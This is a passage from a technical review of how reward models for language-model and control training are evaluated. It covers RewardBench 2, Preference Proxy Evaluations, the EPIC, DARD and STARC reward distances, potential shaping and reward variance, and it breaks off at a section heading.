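In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that benchmarks should report calibration and criticises *RewardBench 2* for ignoring it. This criticism is slightly unfair to *RewardBench 2*, because its questions with many right answers test the sizes of the gaps between scores. Calibration matters for safety gates and routers, but there is little evidence that it helps predict which reward model will train the best policy.

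### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Wen and colleagues used one reward model in place of human judgement. Frick and colleagues asked people to compare the trained language models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, is the one LMArena describes. It contains the 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and a second data set of 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models. 6,120 people had voted on these pairs. The benchmark applies 12 measures to the two data sets.

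To see which measures predict real results, Frick and colleagues used each of nine well-known reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the answer the reward model ranked highest as preferred and another from its ranking, drawn at random, as rejected. They trained on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. They then put the nine trained models and three untrained ones on a public website, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

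The trained models' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, a 44-point gap that means the best would win about 56% of its votes against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the model they started from, which was rated 1,178. Larger reward models did not consistently produce higher ratings. The model trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and one trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than one trained with a 20-billion-parameter reward model from the same family.

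Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. On the checkable answers, accuracy and AUC predicted them better than the measures based on best-of-n curves. A reward model's low category scores predicted the ratings better than its average, raising the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

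Frick and colleagues found that Spearman and Kendall correlations predicted almost nothing. This is consistent with the link between tau and accuracy, because they computed the correlations on rankings of language models, not individual answers. They used each reward model to rank the 20 language models by overall quality, then compared that ranking with the public's. A reward model can get this ranking nearly right while misjudging many individual answers, because the mistakes average out.

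RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and those differences may have reflected something other than quality. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they see as a possible sign of such tuning. Frick and colleagues also object to benchmarks whose bad answers are artificially altered good ones, because a reward model used in training has to judge the mistakes a language model naturally makes.

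With only nine reward models, none of these correlations is very certain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that range is too favourable, because 0.77 was the best result among dozens of combinations of measures and categories. The training method also favoured accuracy, because the reward models only had to rank answers to create the DPO pairs, so the sizes of their score gaps never affected training.

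### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with many right answers. Each prompt outside the last category has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

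Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick one of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. This is strong evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-n performance, but two features of the experiment made a high correlation more likely. The reward models ranged from excellent to terrible, and the answers came from a fairly weak language model. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger language models, but so many of their answers were correct that it made little difference which one a reward model picked.

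They then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, starting from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The best-of-16 averages cover a different set of tests, so they aren't comparable with the PPO averages.

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family as the policy, with similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
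| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made no visible difference after PPO. Four other sets of benchmark scores showed the same pattern.

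Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst model. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but it is little help in choosing among decent ones for PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the reward model as it is.

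### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks still rely mostly on accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 model configurations on pairs of answers and on longer lists, and also checks whether rewording the prompt changes the ranking. A reward model can choose the right answer for every wording and still fail this check by reordering the others.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, compares its rankings with the results of best-of-n and PPO. The Spearman correlations are 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both are higher than for two competing benchmarks, but the values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, where correlations of this size easily arise by chance. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, checks its rankings against best-of-16 results but judges the chosen replies by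 an automatic measure of text similarity. According to the paper, this measure doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one data set, verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also required sound reasons reached 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so they could hardly be used to tell the models apart.

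*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also found a gap between selection and training. It compared several ways of training a reward model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Three of the methods gave similar results in best-of-n, but the true reward soon fell during PPO with two of the three. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking mistake by the harm it would do in training. This usually improves the prediction of training results, though the correlation can still be weak.

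## Comparing rewards in multi-step tasks: EPIC, DARD and STARC

In a multi-step task, a reward model can rank every step correctly and still favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a steady run earns true rewards of 3 and 3, and an uneven run earns 5 and 0. The steady run is better, with a total of 6 against 5. A reward model that squares each reward ranks the individual steps in the same order, but it gives the steady run a total of 18 and the uneven run 25, so a policy trained on it will learn to prefer the uneven run.

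A measure for such tasks therefore has to reflect the spacing of rewards as well as their order. A correlation over individual steps does this, but it is also affected by differences that do not change which behaviour is best, and these can outweigh the differences that matter. EPIC, DARD and STARC are distances between reward functions that remove the irrelevant differences before comparing the rewards.

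### Agreement on steps and on whole runs

A simple precaution is to measure agreement on steps and on whole runs separately, as Adikari and colleagues do for LEMUR. They compared it with two other methods of learning rewards from several teachers. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, the learned rewards agreed with the true ones as follows:

| Method | Spearman correlation, single steps | Kendall correlation, whole runs |
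|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| PbMORL | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| FPbRL | 0.65 | 0.93 |

FPbRL's reward was much worse than LEMUR's at ranking steps but about as good at ranking runs. FPbRL's small lead on runs means little, because six policies make only 15 pairs and one misordered pair changes Kendall's correlation by 0.13. Errors on single steps can cancel out over a run. In Cheetah, a running task, LEMUR's reward had a correlation of 0.71 on steps and 0.94 on runs.

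Despite good agreement on runs, the policy trained with FPbRL made hardly any progress in Hopper. Adikari and colleagues attribute this to the fixed rule FPbRL uses to combine the teachers' rewards, so the learned rewards themselves may not have been the cause.

LEMUR uses the Spearman correlation on steps as its main measure, on the grounds that preferences determine a reward only up to a monotone transformation. The steady and uneven runs show that this reasoning fails when teachers compare stretches of behaviour, as they do in LEMUR. A teacher who prefers 3 and 3 to 5 and 0 has ruled out the squared reward, which would total 18 for the first run and 25 for the second, even though squaring is monotone for non-negative numbers.

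### Potential shaping

Designers often add hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster, such as points for getting closer to a goal. Careless hints can change the task, because the agent may find a way to collect the points over and over without finishing. Potential shaping avoids this. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

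$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that gains reward by entering a state with a high potential pays it back on leaving, or gradually if it stays.

Three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row, and at each step an agent stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in C and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. We assign B a potential of 10 and the other rooms a potential of 0.

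| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | -10 |
| B to B | 0 | -1 |
| B to C | 1 | -9 |
| C to B | 0 | 9 |
| C to C | 1 | 1 |

The shaped reward and the true reward give identical returns from A, even though their correlation over these seven steps is -0.35 and the shaped reward gives the agent points for entering B and penalizes it for reaching the goal. Going straight to C and staying there gives a return of 9 under both rewards. Going to B and staying there gives 0 under both, because the endless series of small penalties that follows exactly cancels the 9 points for entering B.

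This works because the potentials of intermediate states cancel when the shaping terms are summed. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The first term goes to zero as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect.

The arbitrary constants that Bradley-Terry training leaves for each prompt are a special case of potential shaping. When a language model's whole answer is treated as one action, the task has a single step, from the prompt to the end state. If the end state has a potential of 0, shaping adds $-\Phi(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$.

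*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the full list of reward changes that preserve the ordering of all policies in a given environment: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution of reward over the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, redistribution can turn a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100 into a certain payment of 1. It also permits any change to the reward of a step that can't happen. Adding a constant to every step's reward counts as potential shaping when $\gamma$ is below 1.

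If the environment might change, redistribution is no longer safe, because the lottery's odds may differ or an impossible step may become possible. Only shaping and positive scaling are still safe then, and squaring is not safe whether or not the environment changes.

### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore shaping and scaling and nothing else. It first canonicalises each reward function, replacing it by a standard version that is the same however the reward has been shaped:

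$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for random draws. $S$ and $S'$ come independently from a distribution over states, and $A$ comes from a distribution over actions. The four terms do the following:

- $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward of the step itself. If someone has shaped the reward, it contains an unwanted $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$.
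- $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ is the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ for a random state. It contains $-\gamma\Phi(s')$, so adding it cancels the potential of the new state.
- $R(s,A,S')$ is the average reward for leaving $s$. It contains $-\Phi(s)$, so subtracting it cancels the potential of the old state.
- $\gamma R(S,A,S')$ is the discounted average over all pairs of states. Subtracting it removes the constant left over from the other terms.

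For the step from B to C, the shaped reward is -9. The average shaped reward for leaving C is 3.33, the average for leaving B is -6.67, and the overall average is 0. The canonical shaped reward is therefore $-9 + 0.9\times3.33 + 6.67 - 0$, or 0.67. The same calculation for the true reward gives $1+0.3-0.33-0.3$, which is also 0.67. The two canonical rewards match on every other step too.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalised rewards over a coverage distribution, the set of steps on which the evaluator compares them, and turns it into a distance:

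$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.22 for 0.9, 0.71 for 0 and 1 for -1. So EPIC is a correlation that differs from the ordinary one only in the cleaning beforehand. It still depends on which steps the evaluator samples, and it is still sensitive to stretched scores, though evaluators often want that sensitivity in a task with many steps.

The square root makes the number satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This is useful when the true reward is hard to query. An evaluator can build a stand-in that is easier to query and check once that it is within 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned reward within 0.10 of the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the true reward.

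EPIC can also detect differences that training in one environment would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, only one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85.

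### What the regret bound promises

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward:

$$G_R(\pi_R)-G_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward, and $K$ describes how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. If either policy takes a step 50 times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution, $K$ must be at least 50.

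The bound holds in any environment, including untested ones, provided that $K$ is large enough for the policies there. But it is very loose. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, the value of $K$ guaranteed to be large enough is 40,000. The bound then guarantees that regret is below the return of a policy that earns $\|R\|_2$ at every step only if the EPIC distance is less than 0.000002. The bound explains why the distance should matter, but it is too loose to certify a real reward model.

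The distance gives no lower bound on regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so regret is zero however far the learned reward is from the true one.

### Episode returns and the nearest equivalent reward

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC against two simpler distances. Episode-return correlation (ERC) applies the same square-root formula to the correlation between the total rewards of whole runs, which is the correlation shown in the scatter plots from the Atari experiments. NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class) searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward closest to the other.

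ERC is unreliable when runs start in different states, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. In the three-room example, the best run from B has a true return of 10 and the best run from A has 9. Under the shaped reward, their returns are 0 and 9. With suitable potentials, shaping can move the ERC distance between two rewards to 0 or to 1. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only long runs from the same starting state, much as centring removes prompt constants.

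The effect appeared in PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach its centre. One reward is given only at the centre, and the other is a shaped version of it, so the two are equivalent. Their ERC distance was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. Their NPEC distance was 0.58, because NPEC's search stopped before reaching the nearest equivalent reward. Their EPIC distance was below 0.001. The comparison took 31 hours with NPEC and less than two hours with EPIC, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

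### The maze with a mirage

The more demanding test was PointMaze, in which the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by regression on true reward values, from comparisons of runs, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's behaviour from that of an imitating policy. They added Mirage, a reward they had designed to make the distances fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal.

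"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measured each reward's distance from the true reward using steps taken by a random agent, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two. It then trained nine new policies on each reward and recorded their average true return.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | ERC, random | ERC, expert | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | -5.19 |
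| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.091 | -5.47 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.360 | -5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.523 | -27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.803 | 0.722 | -30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | 0.035 | 0.000 | -30.4 |

EPIC separated the two learned rewards that trained good policies from the two that didn't, and it ranked all four in the same order on all three sets of steps. ERC was less stable, and its distance for the comparison-based reward was 14 times as large on expert runs as on random ones. The EPIC distances also predicted returns in a second maze, where the wall was in a different place and policies from the original maze would have run into it.

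The imitation policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards reached returns of -5.43 and -5.05, about as good as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the AIRL rewards failed. The rewards were probably reasonable on the steps that the imitation policies took and unreliable elsewhere, so the success of those policies was weak evidence that the rewards were good.

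Mirage is the most important failure. Its distance from the true reward on random behaviour was 0.017 (a correlation of 0.9994), smaller than the regression reward's, yet policies trained on it ended up with a return of -30.4. The random agent almost never reached the remote state, and the expert was even less likely to go near it. The regret bound allows for this, because $K$ is very large for a policy that spends its time at a state almost absent from the data.

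The mixture revealed the flaw in Mirage because the expert took the agent around the wall and random actions then took it into the trap. Gleave and colleagues conclude that coverage should be broad but plausible. Expert behaviour alone is too narrow, and most pairs of states drawn at random are steps that can't happen. But the mixture reached this trap by chance and might have missed one elsewhere. If a policy trained on the learned reward already exists, the coverage distribution should include its steps too, since the bound requires coverage of both policies.

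### A case where EPIC predicted nothing

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applied EPIC to reward code that language models wrote for simulated robots. In each of five rounds, a method proposed rewards, trained policies on them and revised the code. EPIC measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward that comes with the task.

The distances averaged 0.2 to 0.3 on ten manipulation tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four other simulated control tasks, they were mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. EPIC thus distinguished sensible rewards from random ones, but it didn't predict which of the sensible rewards would train the better policy. The Spearman correlation between distance and benchmark score was -0.08 on the manipulation tasks and 0.08 on the others. Further rounds didn't bring the rewards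 closer to the reference. On the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

EPIC may not be responsible for all of this. The researchers sampled steps only from competent policies, the narrow kind of coverage that Gleave and colleagues warn against. The reference reward is also only one way to specify the task, and on the manipulation tasks the benchmark counted successes instead of adding up that reward. A reward can be far from the reference and still train a successful robot, as some of GPT-4's rewards did in *Eureka*. Still, many evaluators will also have several decent reward models and a reference that is only one of many possible ones.

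### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC's canonicalisation needs the reward for moving from any state to any other. In the three rooms, the averages include a jump from A straight to C, which the agent can't make. A hand-written reward usually has a sensible value for such a step, but a learned one may not, because its training data contains nothing like it.

Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on all seven possible steps but gives 10 instead of 1 for the impossible jump from A to C. Training on it would be the same as training on the true reward. But the error raises the average reward for leaving A, which distorts the canonical reward of every step between A and another room, in either direction. Over the seven possible steps, the correlation after canonicalisation drops to 0.31 and the EPIC distance is 0.59.

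Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to solve this problem. It uses a model of the environment, $T$, to choose the states in the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

The formula is almost the same as EPIC's, but $S'$ is now a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The potentials still cancel, and the correlation and square root are unchanged. The last term can involve an impossible step, because it pairs a state reachable from $s$ with one reachable from $s'$. For the step from A to B, it includes the jump from A to C. In physical tasks the two states are at least close together, so the learned reward is less likely to be wildly wrong.

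Wulfe and colleagues tested the distances in Reacher, where a robot arm moves its tip to a target. For each reward, the table shows the distances computed on random behaviour and the true return of policies trained on that reward.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible steps, noise on impossible ones | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
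| Learned by regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The reward learned from comparisons had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the one learned by regression, but it trained a much worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin. The margin was larger on expert behaviour, where the DARD distance to the true reward was 0.184 for regression and 0.251 for comparisons.

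In the other task, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. EPIC gave both learned rewards distances of about 0.69, roughly what an unrelated reward would get, even though policies trained on either one performed well. DARD gave 0.028 for the reward learned by regression and 0.110 for the one learned from comparisons. The test favoured DARD, because the researchers had deliberately given the networks an input that takes extreme values on impossible steps. Correlation without canonicalisation also did badly, giving distances between 0.64 and 0.67 for both learned rewards and for a version of the true reward changed only by shaping.

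These distances can't be compared between tasks. A reward model with a DARD distance of 0.110 led to a good policy in the task with the balls, while one with a distance of 0.064 led to a poor policy in Reacher. An evaluator can use the distances to rank reward models on the same task with the same coverage, but there is no general threshold for a good reward model.

DARD needs a model of the environment, which can be learned. Learned models gave similar distances in most cases, but the distances were noticeably too low on expert behaviour in Reacher, where the rewards were sensitive to small errors in the predicted state. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because subtracting the averages then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise.

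### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues ask what a distance between rewards would have to guarantee. They call a distance $d$ sound if a small value rules out large regret. Whenever the learned reward $\hat R$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, it must be true that

$$G_R(\pi_1)-G_R(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi)-\min_\pi G_R(\pi)\Big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

for some constant $U$. The left side is the true reward lost by moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, and the bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Unlike the EPIC bound, this covers every pair of policies, which matters because training rarely reaches the best one.

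They call a distance complete if a large value always means that large regret is possible. There must be a fixed positive constant $L$ such that the learned reward always puts in the wrong order, or rates equally, some pair of policies whose true returns differ by at least $L$ times the same range times the distance.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete. The reward with the impossible jump shows that it isn't complete in a known environment, because the EPIC distance was 0.59 even though no regret was possible.

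To see why EPIC isn't sound, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on each day it works and 0 on each day it idles, plus or minus 100 depending on the next day's random weather. A learned reward has the same weather term but gives the agent -1 for working. The weather accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.99995 and their EPIC distance is 0.005. Yet a policy trained on the learned reward will always idle, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. EPIC's regret bound still holds, because it scales with the size of the whole reward, including the weather term, rather than with the part the agent can influence.

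STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that are both sound and complete. Each is computed in three stages:

1. Canonicalise both rewards in a way that removes redistribution over outcomes as well as potential shaping.
2. Normalise them, dividing each by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The most practical canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The evaluator picks any fixed policy $\pi$ and estimates $V^\pi(s)$, the return that it would earn from state $s$ under the reward in question. Then

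$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb E_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of action $a$, the amount gained by taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ from the start.

VAL is easy to check in the three-room example if $\pi$ always stays put. Staying forever in A, B and C is worth 0, 0 and 10 under the true reward, and 0, -10 and 10 under the shaped reward. For the step from B to C, VAL gives $1-0+9$ under the true reward and $-9+10+9$ under the shaped reward, so both come to 10. The impossible jump doesn't affect the result, because VAL uses only outcomes that can occur. In the weather example, averaging over outcomes removes the weather and leaves two rewards that are exact opposites.

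A STARC distance measures the same thing, up to constant factors, as the angle used by Karwowski and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete differ by at most constant factors. Those constants can be large and depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't translate into any particular regret, and one STARC distance can still predict regret better than another. Their conclusion that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially is therefore slightly too strong.

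The STARC paper tested how well 223 different distances between rewards correlated with regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778, DARD 0.782 and STARC with VAL 0.856. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of normalisation and distance measure, but some of those choices mattered more than the canonicalisation. With one unsuitable combination, EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052.

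The environments in this experiment were small enough for Skalse and colleagues to compute everything exactly. In Reacher, which is continuous, they had to estimate the distances from samples. The distances range from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, with unrelated rewards at 1.41.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
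| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | not known |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but the numbers are far off. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart, when equivalent rewards should be 0 apart and unrelated ones about 1.41. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it, but that can't explain why the distance to the opposite reward was too small. More likely, errors in the estimated values added separate noise to each canonicalised reward, which weakens any correlation, positive or negative, and pulls every distance towards 1.41. An evaluator should therefore always include a shaped copy of the true reward as a check. If its distance from the true reward isn't close to 0, the other distances are only good for ranking.

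The soundness guarantee is also limited to the exact distance over all possible steps. An estimate from sampled steps can miss a mirage, just as it can with EPIC. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the theorems on distribution shift, in which a reward model has a low error on its data and still leads to high regret.

### What each distance requires

| Distance | Where it needs both rewards | What it needs from the environment |
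|---|---|---|
| ERC | Whole recorded runs, preferably from one starting state | Nothing more |
| EPIC | Recorded steps and arbitrary pairs of states | Nothing more |
| DARD | Recorded steps and nearby simulated ones | A model that predicts the next state |
| STARC with VAL | A broad sample of steps, and runs of one fixed policy | The ability to run that policy and sample outcomes |

All of them except ERC need a true reward that can score new steps. A fixed set of human ratings isn't enough, because canonicalisation needs rewards for steps that nobody has rated. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact canonicalisation under EPIC needs every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, the averages have to be estimated from samples. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the distances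 for offline evaluation when data with true rewards are available, because they don't require training a policy. In practice, this mostly limits them to simulated tasks, or tasks where a trusted reward model can replace the true reward.

If the environment may change after training, EPIC is the natural choice, provided that the rewards are sensible on unfamiliar steps. In a fixed environment, STARC with VAL has better guarantees and did better in the random environments, but it requires estimating a value function for each reward, and poor estimates can distort the comparison. DARD doesn't need value functions but has no proven regret bound.

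Published uses of these distances come almost entirely from simulated control. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to language models. The paper fine-tunes vision-language reward models, which score how well a camera image matches a written description of the goal. The fine-tuning teaches them simple facts about each task, for example that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning equally far to the right. The EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four tasks, with the largest drop from 0.43 to 0.28 and the smallest from 0.34 to 0.31. Policies also learned faster in every task. Because both measures improved every time, the results are consistent with EPIC predicting training success but are a weak test of it.

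When a language model writes a whole answer in one step, the correlation after centring within prompts already gives an evaluator most of what these distances offer. In this setting, VAL subtracts from each score the average score of the policy's answers to the same prompt, so comparing the results amounts to computing that correlation. EPIC would be a worse choice here because it draws actions without regard to the state, so it would have to score each prompt paired with answers written for other prompts.

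The distances could be more useful for reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning or an agent's work. EPIC would need a score for jumping from one half-finished proof to an unrelated one, which makes no sense. VAL would need only continuations that the language model can write, but enough of them to estimate the future reward from every sampled point under both the learned and the true reward.

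## Why a reward model that ranks accurately can still train a policy badly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. Sometimes it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy usually produces, so the scores provide little training signal. In other cases, the policy settles on a common, mediocre answer before it learns to produce a rarer, better one. Ranking measures and distances between rewards don't detect either problem because they don't account for how the policy learns.

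### How policy gradient moves probability

Most RLHF training uses policy gradient methods, such as PPO. The policy produces some outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those that score above the policy's current average more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest case, each output $y$ has its own adjustable number, the logit $\theta_y$, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

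$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]\big)$$

The bracket is the output's advantage, its score minus the average. The factor $\pi(y)$ is there because an output influences training only when the policy produces it. An output with a probability of 50% and an advantage of 0.8 gets a push eight times as strong as one with a probability of 5% and an advantage of 1.

The tilted policies behind the covariance formula have no such factor. Tilting always raises an output's odds against a lower-scoring one, however rare the output is. The natural policy gradient method would achieve this in practice, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the language model, which takes far too much computation.

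### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues, studies how the spread of the scores affects training. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, the reward variance is

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the scores, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. If three equally likely answers score 3, 2 and 1, the variance is 0.67. If they score 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99, the order is the same but the variance is 0.00007. Rare answers add little to the variance. An answer that scores 10 points above the rest but has a probability of one in a million adds only 0.0001.

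Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time it takes to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{1/3}}$$

where the variance is that of the starting policy. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an output and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The theorem covers any reward, so low variance in the learned reward also delays gains in the true reward.

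The proof first bounds the size of the gradient. When every output has its own logit, the squared length of the gradient for one prompt is the sum of $\pi(y)^2$ times the squared advantage. This can't exceed the sum of $\pi(y)$ times the squared advantage, which is the reward variance, so if the variance is tiny, the gradient is small too. But a small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. The harder part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so the policy stays close to where it began for a long time, and no reward can rise much during that time.

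Multiplying the scores by a constant fixes a reward model whose only fault is that all its scores are a thousand times too small, and developers usually normalise scores anyway. But it doesn't help much when the scores differ mainly on answers that the policy almost never produces. Most batches of sampled answers will contain none of these, so the estimated gradient will be mostly noise, which larger scores amplify. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling up the rewards didn't change the results.

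Low variance guarantees slow training, but the theorem doesn't show that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. Developers also use variance to choose training prompts. According to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), some drop prompts that the policy solves too often or too rarely, and others sample prompts in proportion to their variance. If answers score 1 or 0 and the policy is right with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a prompt it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time.

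High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, because random scores can also have high variance, and a policy trained on them would learn nothing useful.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

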